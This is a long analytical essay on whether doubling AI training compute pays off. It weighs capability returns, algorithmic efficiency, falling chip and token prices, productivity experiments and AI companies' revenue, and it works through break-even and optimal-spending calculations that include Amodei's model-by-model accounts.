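If efficiency grows by a factor of 3 to 6 a year, each doubling of compute adds about 3 to 4 points, roughly half of what it would add if all the progress were credited to compute. Whether returns look linear also depends on how much of the progress is credited to compute. If all of it is, a doubling of compute more than doubles the time horizon, so returns measured in task length would be better than linear. But if efficiency grows even threefold a year, the same doubling lengthens the horizon by 70%, and returns are diminishing.

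Estimates of efficiency growth depend on estimates of the return to compute, because researchers measure better methods by the amount of extra compute that would produce the same gain. If they underestimate the return to compute, they will need a larger gain in efficiency to explain the same progress. An estimate that efficiency grows 50-fold a year may therefore reflect very fast improvement in methods or an underestimate of the return to compute.

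Even 3 to 4 points is probably too high for training compute alone, because the trend also includes models that reason for longer. Epoch AI puts progress for non-reasoning models at only 6 points a year. If each year their training compute grew fivefold and their methods became 3 to 6 times as efficient, each doubling of compute was worth 1.2 to 1.5 points. By the same rough rule, a gain of that size would lengthen the time horizon by 18% to 24%. The range happens to include 20%, but it depends on too many assumptions to count as a measurement. Excluding reasoning models also makes the return to compute look too low if larger models benefit more from learning to reason.

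The biggest gap is in the data for 2026. Grok 4, released in July 2025, is still the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary, which gives no compute figure for any of the stronger models released since. The fivefold growth rate is a trend since 2020, and each new model may not have kept to it. According to the Epoch AI essay, capabilities improved in the year before it was published without much growth in training compute. If training compute for recent models has only doubled each year, the same calculation gives 4 to 6 points per doubling instead of 3 to 4. The calculation also assumes that progress in methods doesn't depend on compute. If it does, we could infer little from the slower growth about the return to a doubling.

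### What a doubling costs

Better chips and methods make doubling compute cheaper, even if the capability gain stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. It also estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has risen fivefold a year while their cost has risen 3.5-fold, so each doubling of compute has raised the cost of a run by about 72% instead of 100%. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times what its P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

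A training run with twice the compute of a $500m run would cost $1bn today, but about $670m in a year if prices follow the trend in chip performance. If methods also became three times as efficient, the developer could double effective compute for about $220m, less than half the cost of the original run. Waiting has drawbacks, but a developer has to compare doubling compute now with doubling it later, as well as with not doubling it at all.

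Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, calls the compute in a scaling law "logical compute" and counts it as though every parameter took part in every step and every number had the same precision. A developer can do the same logical compute with less energy by using better chips, less precise numbers or a design that activates only part of the model at a time. The energy required is

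energy = logical compute / efficiency

so a developer with a fixed supply of power can keep increasing logical compute as long as efficiency keeps rising.

*The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) gives an example in which lowering the loss by 32% takes about 3,000 times the compute used in the first year. At constant power, this would take about 3,000 years with no gains in efficiency, about 20 years if efficiency doubled every two years, and about 6 if it doubled every six months. The example leaves out the irreducible loss, so the number of years shouldn't be taken as a forecast. But it shows how a field with severely diminishing returns can still improve quickly.

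The price of using models has fallen even faster than the price of chips. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a September 2026 report by Emberson and Roodman, who measured the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year.

Other estimates vary widely with the task. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Another Epoch AI estimate ranges from 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance chosen, so an average rate is a poor guide to any particular job. Gundlach's team also found that the price of running the latest frontier models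 on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Always using the best model may therefore cost more each year, even though last year's capability becomes much cheaper.

The prices customers pay have fallen more slowly. Fortune (2026) reports data on American businesses' AI spending from Ramp, a corporate spending platform. The average price of a million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 by September. At that rate, it would fall nearly threefold in a year. This average isn't adjusted for quality, so it misses any improvement in what a token can do. It also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, and the share of usage going to frontier models dropped from about 53% to 45% between early August and September. Even with a 41% lower token price, a task would cost 77% more if a model needed three times as many tokens to finish it.

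None of these price series measures the return to training compute directly. Prices can fall because of better chips, smaller models or lower profit margins, and training a better model at great expense may not change the price of older capabilities.

### Whether better methods change the curve itself

Ord argues that efficiency gains lower the constant in a scaling law but not the exponent. In the power law A = kC^g, with k a constant, suppose better methods make each operation worth e operations under the old methods. Then

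A = k(eC)^g = (ke^g) × C^g

With g = 0.263, a tenfold gain in efficiency makes the model 83% more capable at any amount of compute, but the next doubling of compute still adds 20%. If Ord is right, better methods reduce the compute needed for each gain in capability but don't make the returns diminish more slowly.

The effect of a new method can be cleanly separated from the effect of compute only if the method helps equally at every scale, and some don't. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives an example of each kind. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a model within a stable range, speeds up training in small and large models alike. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, does little for a small model but became important as models grew. A method whose benefit keeps growing with compute can make the curve of capability against compute steeper.

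Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with older and newer methods. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. They also compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked several improvements made since 2017.

The Transformers had nearly the same exponent with and without the later improvements. Together, the changes the researchers tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, however, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from 6.3 times the efficiency at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Ord's point therefore fits the small improvements since 2017 but not the move from LSTMs to Transformers, which was the largest change in the study.

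A steeper scaling curve matters more as compute grows. Suppose capability scales with compute to the power of 0.20 under an old method and 0.263 under a new one. One doubling of compute makes a model 15% more capable under the old method and 20% more capable under the new one. Ten doublings make it 4 times as capable under the old method and 6.2 times as capable under the new one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the scale of 2023's leading models and attributed 88% of the efficiency gain, measured on a log scale, to two changes whose effects depend on scale. These were the Transformer and the switch from Kaplan's advice on dividing compute to Hoffmann's, which makes little difference in small runs and more in large ones. This is a bold extrapolation, because no Transformer in the scaling experiments had more than 29 million parameters, and the researchers extended the LSTM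 results from below 10^17 FLOP to 10^23, a factor of more than a million.

They may also have missed gains that depend on scale. They assumed that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, save a constant factor of two. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the paper, objected that the evidence understates the benefit because it isn't based on the best amount of data for each design.

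When a method's benefit grows with compute, there is no single correct way to divide the credit for progress between compute and methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another, using better methods, with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods appear to be about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had used the new methods with 10^25 FLOP, matching the result with the old methods would take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which makes the new methods only 2.5 times as efficient at that scale.

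Both calculations explain the same tenfold rise in effective compute, but they give compute different amounts of credit:

| Order of the changes | Gain from methods | Gain from 3 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| More compute first, then new methods | 3.3× | 3× |
| New methods first, then more compute | 2.5× | 4× |

With the new methods already in place, tripling physical compute is worth as much as quadrupling it under the old ones, so each doubling is worth about 26% more. The estimate of 3 to 4 ECI points per doubling of effective compute would then understate the return to physical compute under current methods.

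Davidson thinks the difference is usually small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, before compute has grown much, but it can be large over longer periods. In another of his invented examples, a method saves only 10% when researchers discover it but becomes four times as efficient as the alternative after a thousandfold increase in compute. Studies that cover a decade of progress are therefore likely to attribute gains to better methods that also required more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as weak evidence against using past algorithmic progress to predict future progress.

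A developer deciding whether to double compute needs to know how much capability rises with compute under its current methods. It can estimate this by training several smaller models with those methods. Outsiders have to compare released models, which differ in many ways at once. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the results of running new methods at the previous year's scale, which would show how much of their progress they could have made without buying more compute.

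## What a gain in capability is worth in money

Steeply diminishing technical returns hardly matter if a 20% better model earns its developer three times as much. If it earns only 5% more, the added income may not cover the cost of the extra compute, even when technical returns are good.

### Altman's argument

Sam Altman made the best-known case for large rewards in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay. He starts from the claim that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources. He adds that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the value to society of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

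Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, took up the first claim later that month in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Satya Nadella* (2025). Asked where AI would create value, he named the companies that run the largest data centres, because if intelligence is the logarithm of compute, "whoever can do lots of compute is a big winner". That is a good argument for selling compute, since customers need several times as much for each step up in intelligence, but it doesn't show that each step is worth what they pay for it.

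Altman's argument works mathematically because an exponential can undo a logarithm. Let C be compute relative to some starting model, A capability and V value. If A = ln C and value grows exponentially with capability, so that V = e^(kA) for some positive number k, then

V = e^(k ln C) = C^k

Value is therefore a power of compute. The blog post by just a tourist gives the case k = 1, in which value is exactly proportional to compute, and calls it a toy equation. Other values of k give very different results:

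| k | Value after one doubling of compute | Value after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1.2 times | 6.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 1,024 times |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 32,768 times |

Value grows exponentially with capability in every row, but returns to compute are diminishing in the first two rows, linear in the third and increasing in the fourth. Returns are at least linear only if value grows fast enough with capability to at least double each time compute doubles.

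Super-exponential growth eventually beats any fixed value of k, but this can take a very large increase in compute. Suppose V = e^(0.02A²). The elasticity of value with respect to compute is then 0.04 × ln C, which rises from zero as compute grows. It reaches 1, the point at which returns stop diminishing, only after compute has grown about 70 billionfold.

The argument therefore depends almost entirely on Altman's claim about value, but he gives no data for it and doesn't define a unit of intelligence. If intelligence means the logarithm of resources, a statement about value and intelligence is a statement about value and resources, and the logarithm drops out.

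The link can also be described with the value elasticity v, where V = A^v. With v = 1, a model that is 20% more capable is worth 20% more. If capability follows the power law A = C^g, then V = C^(gv), and at g = 0.263 value doubles with every doubling of compute if v is 3.8. If capability is logarithmic, no fixed v makes value double every time. In the earlier logarithmic example, where each doubling of compute adds 0.2 to capability, v = 3.8 doubles value the first time, but after ten doublings value is only 65 times higher, compared with 1,024 times if it had doubled each time.

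### Why value might rise faster than capability

Many uses of AI have a minimum standard. As "just a tourist" points out, a self-driving system that is almost safe is a liability, and a trading forecast slightly below break-even loses money.

An invented example shows how this affects v. A company pays a person $100 to do a job. A model can attempt it for $5, but someone has to check the result, which costs $40, and the person does the job after all if the model has failed. If the model succeeds with probability p, the company saves 100p − 45 dollars per job. In this table, each success rate is 20% higher than the one before:

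| Success rate | Saving per job | Saving compared with the row above | Implied v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.0% | −$5.0 | – | – |
| 48.0% | $3.0 | – | – |
| 57.6% | $12.6 | 4.2 times | 7.9 |
| 69.1% | $24.1 | 1.9 times | 3.6 |
| 82.9% | $37.9 | 1.6 times | 2.5 |
| 99.5% | $54.5 | 1.4 times | 2.0 |

Even for this simple job, no single value of v fits every gain. The first 20% gain turns a useless model into a barely useful one, and the next quadruples the saving. After that v falls steadily, because the cost of checking matters less as the savings grow. But if the company trusted the 99.5% model enough to stop checking, the last gain would raise the saving to $94.5, 2.5 times the saving in the row above, and v would rise back to 5.

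Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, makes a similar argument in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). She writes that customers want finished work and should count the cost of retries, supervision and mistakes as well as tokens. By that measure, an expensive model can cost less overall, but a cheap model is the better choice whenever it meets the standard the work requires.

Automating a whole job can also be worth much more than automating most of it. If a job has ten duties and a model can do nine, the employer still needs someone for the tenth. Learning that last duty makes the model only 11% more capable, measured by the number of duties it can do, but it may save the rest of a salary. The blog post makes the same point about programming, where a tool that helps with ten-minute tasks is convenient, but one that reliably finishes tasks that take several hours can take over work from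 a person.

One trained model can also serve many customers. OpenAI claims more than one billion active users, so an improvement worth $1 a year to each is worth over $1 billion a year. A large customer base makes every gain worth more, but it doesn't raise v, because it makes the old model worth more too. A better model raises v only if it attracts new customers or new uses.

Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, expects this and cites Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource in total when it becomes more efficient to use. A company that once had lawyers read only its largest contracts might have a model review all of them. Whether the seller earns more depends on how much use rises when the price falls. OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% in July 2026, so customers would have to use it five times as much to keep its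 revenue the same.

### Why value might rise more slowly

Work that AI can't speed up limits the value of speeding up the rest. Suppose AI handles half the work on a project. If it does that half ten times as fast as a person, the whole project goes 1.82 times as fast. Doubling the AI's speed raises this to 1.90 times, a gain of less than 5%, and even an infinitely fast AI could only double the project's original pace.

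Customers also take time to change how they work, which delays the income from a better model. In an Epoch AI and Ipsos survey of 1,106 employed American adults, published in August 2026, one in five said that AI now did work they once gave to a colleague or contractor. Most hadn't made that change, although models had been able to do many such tasks for some time.

For many tasks an older model is already good enough. Tunguz calculates in *Model release exhaustion* that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models, go to models that are not state of the art. The six models that handle most of those tokens deliver about 77% of the best model's performance and cost 2.5% as much as Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's top models. Most of this usage therefore comes from developers who decline to pay 40 times as much for about 30% more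 performance.

Token counts understate the value of the best models, though. If the other 16% of tokens cost as much as Fable 5 and the rest cost 2.5% as much, the 16% would account for about 88% of spending. A developer might use a cheap model for a million routine messages and an expensive one for the few tasks where a mistake would be serious.

Price matters more when a cheaper model is nearly as capable. Lindy, a start-up, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its chief executive said the switch saved millions (The Decoder, *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*). Routing software can make such choices automatically for each request, and Mills (2026) argues in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* that this turns models into interchangeable commodities. A better model then earns more only on requests that cheaper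 models handle badly.

### What professionals gain from a larger model

Experiments can test the link between compute and value by giving similar people different models and measuring their work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators to translate from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. He randomly assigned them to one of 13 models or to no AI. Each text took about ten minutes, and translators earned a $2 bonus for any translation that expert graders scored at least 6 out of 7.

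Translators with a model took 31% less time than those without one. Among those with a model, ten times the training compute cut the time by another 12.3% and raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations. It also raised earnings, which depend on both speed and quality, by $0.19 a minute from an average of $1.18, or 16.1%. That is just under 5% per doubling of compute. The estimate is rough, since the standard error in Merali's table implies a range of about 1% to 9%.

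A tenfold increase in compute cut task time by 21.1% for slower translators but by only 4.9% for faster ones. The same model can therefore be worth much more to one customer than to another, and its average value depends on who uses it.

The 5% gain is small compared with a doubling of compute, but it applies to a large total wage bill. For a million workers earning $50,000 a year each, 5% more output would be worth $2.5 billion a year. The developer would receive only part of that, because workers and employers would keep some of it.

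In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) repeated the experiment with longer and more varied work. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, such as interpreting a statistical test or preparing slides. As before, each had one of 13 models or none. This time, ten times the compute cut the time by about 6%, or a little under 2% per doubling. The margin of error runs from a 16% reduction to a 6% increase, so the experiment can't rule out that compute made no difference to speed.

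The study's headline result, an 8% cut in task time for each year of model progress, is stronger. But Merali coded people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the apparent yearly trend is the difference between having AI and not having it. His estimate that compute caused 56% of the improvement is much less precise than it looks. It compares this trend with the compute result, which is uncertain and comes only from people who had a model.

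Merali also projects that continued progress could raise American productivity by about 20% over a decade. The projection starts from an 81% rise in earnings per minute for people with any AI, measured against an adjusted baseline of $0.69. The unadjusted averages in his tables rise 50%, from $0.98 to $1.47. Using 50% instead, with the rest of the calculation unchanged, gives a productivity gain of about 14%.

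Merali also had graders score the quality of answers that the models produced alone, on tasks that needed no outside tools. Ten times the compute raised those scores by 0.51 points out of 7, and the best models averaged over 6, compared with 3.52 for people working alone. When people worked with the models, however, the average was about 4.35 whether the model was weak or strong. People improved the weak models' answers but made the strong models' answers worse. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a benefit as large as the one the models showed on their own.

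If this holds outside the experiment, the same increase in compute can be worth a lot to a company that uses the model's answers directly, yet add nothing to the quality of the work at a company whose staff rewrite them. Companies might learn to leave good answers alone, so the loss may be temporary, but a developer can't count on receiving that value as soon as the model improves.

Both experiments probably miss some of the value of better models. The tasks were short and people could already do them without AI, so the results leave out work that only a stronger model makes possible. Participants in the second experiment used an ordinary chat window with few tools, and the gains were much smaller on tasks that required several steps in other software. Today's agents can do many of those steps themselves.

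People who use such agents every day report far larger gains. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes surveys of Anthropic's employees in which the estimated speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The extra speed over working without AI therefore grew twelvefold. The forecasters think the employees probably overestimate the benefit, and they treat part of the rise as temporary because the newest model was above the company's usual trend. One of them estimated that the extra speed doubles every five months, which is still about a fivefold increase a year. These are opinions about one kind of work at one company, and the gains come from all improvements in the models and tools, including those that took no extra compute.

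### How much developers follow the best model

Another way to estimate value is to see how customers respond when one model is better than others. They seem to respond less than they used to, as the title of The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* suggests. EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) reports that a 10-point advantage in measured intelligence went with 20% more developer traffic in October 2026, down from nearly 69% more at the end of 2025.

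Calculating v from this requires a scale on which percentage gains are meaningful. If the typical model scored 50, ten points would be a 20% gain, and v would have fallen from 2.9 to 1. If it scored 25, ten points would be a 40% gain, and v would have fallen from 1.6 to 0.5. Either way, the response to a better model is only about a third as strong as it was.

EconoTimes gives no margin of error or method, and it warns that the figures don't prove that intelligence caused the traffic. A well-known company might attract developers and also have the best model. Traffic also differs from revenue, since a company can lose traffic and still earn more if its remaining customers pay higher prices.

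The figure also describes how customers divide their use among models, which can change even if total spending doesn't. A developer whose model improves by 10 points may gain 20% more traffic by taking it from competitors. If every developer's model improves by 10 points, none gains an advantage, and total use might rise by much more or much less than 20%.

Better models seem to make some people use AI more. *Better models ambitious work*, from Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, reports that messages per user rose 47% in software and 54% in media and advertising, and connects these increases with better models. But people also tend to use a tool more as they get used to it, so a rise over time doesn't measure the effect of the models alone. More messages per user can also be a bad sign if users need several attempts to get what they want.

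### Why OpenAI's revenue rose in step with its compute

The strongest-looking evidence for linear returns comes from OpenAI's accounts. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, writes that the company's ability to serve customers, as measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute". She measures compute by the electrical power of the data centres, in gigawatts, and revenue at an annual rate:

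| Year | Compute | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2bn | $10bn |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6bn | $10bn |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20bn | about $10.5bn |

Compute grew 9.5-fold over the two years and revenue about tenfold. A power law through the first and last years has an exponent of 1.02, which would mean revenue doubles with every doubling of compute.

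But OpenAI uses much of this compute to answer customers' questions. It could triple both its compute and its revenue by running the same model for three times as many customers. This would be a linear return to serving more people, and it would not measure the return to training a more capable model.

Revenue can also drive compute, because a company with more paying customers needs more chips and can afford them. Friar believes more compute would have brought in customers faster. This is plausible if OpenAI was turning customers away or limiting their use, but the totals aren't enough to tell how much faster.

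Gigawatts are also an imperfect measure of compute, because newer chips do more operations with the same power. If operations per watt rose by, for illustration, 40% a year, compute would have grown nearly 19-fold over the two years. The exponent would then fall to about 0.8, which means returns would be diminishing when measured in operations, even though they look linear in gigawatts.

### Revenue and the capabilities index

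Comparing revenue with capability instead of compute avoids counting data centres that only serve more customers. The AI Futures Project estimates that revenue grows about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. If each doubling of training compute adds 3 to 4 points, as estimated earlier, it multiplies revenue by 10^(3/15) to 10^(4/15), or 1.6 to 1.8. The same estimate for models without reasoning was 1.2 to 1.5 points per doubling, which would multiply revenue by about 1.2 to 1.3.

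If we assume, for illustration, that doubling compute makes a model 20% more capable, a 1.6- to 1.8-fold rise in revenue per doubling implies a v between about 2.5 and 3.4. Merali's translators earned just under 5% more per doubling, which implies a v of about a quarter on the same assumption. The value of v also depends on how capability is measured. By Epoch's rough conversion, a 15-point gain on the index makes METR's time horizon eight times as long, so if capability means task length, a tenfold rise in revenue over those 15 points would give a v of only about 1.1.

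None of these measures v. The index and AI companies' revenue rose quickly over the same years, but so did public awareness of AI, the number of products that use it and companies' willingness to pay for it. Revenue would have grown even if the models had stayed the same, because many people who could have benefited from the 2024 models had not yet tried them.

At the recent pace, the index rises 15 points in about a year. The next table shows what happens to the estimate if part of a tenfold rise in revenue over that year would have come from wider adoption alone:

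| Growth that adoption would have brought anyway | Growth left for better models | Revenue per doubling of compute, at 3 points | Revenue per doubling of compute, at 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 times | 5 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 times | 3.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 2 times | 1.15 times | 1.2 times |

The figure also varies by company. OpenAI's revenue grew about 3.3-fold between 2024 and 2025, while the best score on the index rose by about 14 points a year. If OpenAI's models improved at that pace, its revenue grew about 3.6-fold per 15 points, or by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 per doubling of compute, before any correction for adoption.

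Removing all the growth that comes from adoption would be a mistake in the other direction, because better models are one reason people adopt AI. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* notes that use can grow without any new users, and that ChatGPT messages grew faster than weekly users between June 2024 and June 2025. Probably some users had found that newer models could do more, and others had formed a habit. Friar reports that people send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

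Revenue also reflects improvements that aren't in the model. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games, by changing how its software kept track of earlier work. The model itself didn't change. Customers may pay more for a product improved this way, but the extra revenue isn't a return to training compute.

Some of the revenue may not reflect what users think the models are worth. One reader objected on the AI Futures Project's blog that much of AI companies' income in 2026 comes from corporate trials and from deals in which suppliers help to finance their own customers, which would make v look too high. Another pointed out that competition could keep revenue low however capable the models became, which would make v look too low.

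AI companies could measure v much better than outsiders can. A company could offer each of several similar groups of new customers a model trained with a different amount of compute, keep the price and the product the same, and compare what the groups spend over several months. Adoption, marketing and the economy would affect all the groups alike, so most of the difference in spending would come from the models.

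## When a 20% gain pays for doubling compute

A developer can decide whether to double a model's planned training compute by comparing the cost of the extra compute with the extra money the better model would earn. The rule below applies this comparison to a doubling that raises capability by 20%. The rule and its break-even figures are original calculations from stated assumptions, not findings from any company or study.

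Let K be the cost of the compute for the smaller version of the model, and let V be what that version would earn over its life, after the cost of running it for customers. If the price of compute stays the same, doubling costs another K. The larger model is 1.2 times as capable, so with a value elasticity of v it earns 1.2^v times as much. Doubling therefore pays if

V(1.2^v − 1) > K

or, dividing both sides, if V/K is greater than 1/(1.2^v − 1).

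| v | Rise in earnings from a doubling | V/K needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 10.5 |
| 1 | 20% | 5 |
| 2 | 44% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 73% | 1.4 |
| 3.8 | 100% | 1 |

Suppose that v = 1 and K is $10 billion. If the smaller model would earn $60 billion, doubling compute adds $12 billion in revenue and is worth its cost. If the smaller model would earn $40 billion, doubling adds only $8 billion, so profit falls from $30 billion to $28 billion. A model can therefore be profitable even if the last doubling wasn't worth its cost.

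Capability and v matter here only through the percentage they add to earnings. The previous section's estimates of value per doubling ranged from just under 5%, for translators' earnings, to about 80%, for AI companies' revenue before any correction for wider adoption. The V/K needed would be just over 20 at the lowest estimate and about 1.25 at the highest.

K has to include more than the cost of the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found from the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that most research compute went to other work, such as experiments. If that work grows along with the final run, K for a $500 million run is more than $1 billion, and at v = 1 the model has to earn more than $5 billion, not $2.5 billion, to justify a doubling. If the developer has already trained the smaller model and must start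 again, the larger one costs an extra 2K instead of K, so every figure in the last column of the table doubles.

### Why each further doubling is harder to justify

Each doubling costs twice as much as the one before, but it raises earnings by the same percentage. V/K is therefore multiplied by 1.2^v / 2 each time, which at v = 1 is a fall of 40%. A developer that starts with a $1 billion run and earnings of $20 billion gets these results:

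| Doubling | V/K beforehand | Extra earnings | Extra cost | Total profit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 | $4.0bn | $1bn | $22.0bn |
| 2nd | 12 | $4.8bn | $2bn | $24.8bn |
| 3rd | 7.2 | $5.8bn | $4bn | $26.6bn |
| 4th | 4.3 | $6.9bn | $8bn | $25.5bn |

The first three doublings pay for themselves, but the fourth doesn't, even though it adds more to earnings than any of the others. If capability grew logarithmically with compute instead of as a power law, each doubling would add the same $4 billion to earnings, and the third would only break even.

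Many more doublings pay for themselves when v is higher. From the same starting point, seven do at v = 2 and nineteen do at v = 3. The nineteenth would bring the cost of the run to about $520 trillion, far more than the world economy produces in a year, so something other than the return on compute would stop the developer long before then.

### The most profitable size of run

Developers don't have to buy compute in doublings. If earnings grow as the power gv of compute, and cost grows in proportion to compute, then V = aK^(gv), where a is a constant, and profit is aK^(gv) − K. Spending one more dollar on compute adds gv × V/K dollars to earnings. The developer should keep spending until that figure has fallen to 1, which happens when

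K = gvV

At v = 1, compute should therefore cost 26% of what the model earns, a V/K of 3.8. This is lower than the 5 needed for a full doubling because the last part of a doubling is worth less than the first. A developer whose V/K is between 3.8 and 5 should buy more compute, but less than twice as much. Missing the best size slightly loses little profit. In the example above, the most profitable run costs $9.5 billion and makes a profit of $26.7 billion, compared with $26.6 billion for an $8 billion run.

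This formula works only if gv is less than 1, so with a 20% gain per doubling, v must be below 3.8. If gv equals 1, earnings double with every doubling of compute and V/K never changes, so either every doubling pays or none does. If gv is greater than 1, V/K rises with each doubling, so a large enough run always makes a profit and a larger one always makes more. In both cases there is no best size, and something else has to limit the developer, such as the supply of chips or the number of customers.

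### Amodei's model-by-model accounts

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that an AI company can lose more money every year even though each of its models is profitable. He gave an example to Stripe co-founder John Collison on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* in 2025. A company spends $100m training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200m in 2024. In 2024 the company also spends $1 billion training a second model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, when the company spends $10 billion on a third. The company loses $100m in 2023, $800m in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025, but each of the first two models brings in twice what it cost to train.

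Dubach points out in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that the example works only if customers keep paying enough for each improvement to maintain that twofold return. Ten times the compute has to bring in ten times the revenue, so gv has to be 1. Amodei told Collison that this is roughly what happens. He said that if ten times the spending takes a model from the level of a smart undergraduate to that of a smart PhD student, drug companies often say the better model is worth about ten times as much. He offered no data for this, and what customers say a model is worth may differ from what they will pay.

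In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei gave a version that includes the cost of serving customers. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, leaving a profit of $2 billion after training and serving costs. Meanwhile, the company spends $10 billion on the model's successor. Amodei called these numbers stylised and didn't say what the successor would earn.

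The rule can fill that gap. If ten times the money buys ten times the compute, the successor earns 3 × 10^(gv) billion dollars after serving costs. With g = 0.263, the results are:

| v | Successor's earnings | Successor's profit | Most profitable size of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.5bn | −$4.5bn | $0.7bn |
| 2 | $10.1bn | $0.1bn | $2.6bn |
| 2.3 | $12.1bn | $2.1bn | $4.5bn |
| 3 | $18.5bn | $8.5bn | $60bn |
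| 3.8 | $30bn | $20bn | no practical limit |

At v = 2 the successor earns back its $10 billion training cost, but the company could have made a $2 billion profit by training another $1 billion model instead. The extra $9 billion breaks even only when v is about 2.3. Even then the company would have overspent, because raising spending from $5 billion to $10 billion adds only $4.1 billion to earnings. The profit on the earlier part of the increase makes up for the loss on that last doubling.

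In the last column, raising v from 2 to 3 makes the best run 23 times as expensive. None of the evidence on v is precise enough to tell those two values apart, so two sensible companies could read the same evidence and choose training budgets that differ by a factor of ten or more.

The example also assumes that the market stays the same size. If wider adoption tripled what any model could earn by the time the successor went on sale, another $1 billion model would earn $9 billion. The successor would then need to earn only twice as much to justify its extra cost, which requires a v of about 1.1. If adoption doubled earnings, v would have to be 1.5. A fast-growing market can therefore justify a much larger run even when customers don't value capability highly. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year since 2023, though he expected the growth to slow.

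### How much compute should go to training

A company that has already bought its compute still has to divide it between training new models and serving customers. Amodei gave Patel the example of a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half of the compute serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half goes to training, so the company makes a profit of $50 billion. Patel asked why a company that expected fast progress wouldn't put more than half into training and give up the profit.

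Amodei replied that going from 50% to 70% would give the company only 1.4 times as much training compute. Because returns are logarithmic, each dollar of that extra $20 billion would be worth much less, and the money might do more good if spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers. A company that only trained models would have no revenue to pay for the next year's compute, while one that never trained another model would fall behind and lose its customers. He concluded that logarithmic returns lead a company to spend a middling share ("not 5%, not 95%") on training.

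A simple model gives a more exact answer. Suppose the company puts a share s of its compute into training and sells everything it can produce with the rest. The price customers pay is proportional to the value of the model, which is proportional to s^(gv), and the amount it can sell is proportional to 1 − s. Revenue is therefore proportional to

s^(gv) × (1 − s)

A small increase in s raises the price by a proportion gv/s for each unit of increase, and cuts sales by a proportion 1/(1 − s). Revenue is highest where the two are equal, which gives

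s = gv / (1 + gv)

| v | Best share for training | Revenue at a 50% share, compared with the best share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 69% |
| 1 | 21% | 80% |
| 2 | 34% | 93% |
| 3 | 44% | 99% |
| 3.8 | 50% | 100% |

Amodei's claim that the share of compute used for training should be neither 5% nor 95% holds for any v between 0.2 and 72, so it is very safe. His figure of 50% requires a much stronger assumption, because it is the best share only if gv = 1. At v = 1, a company that used half its compute for training would earn slightly less than one that used 5%.

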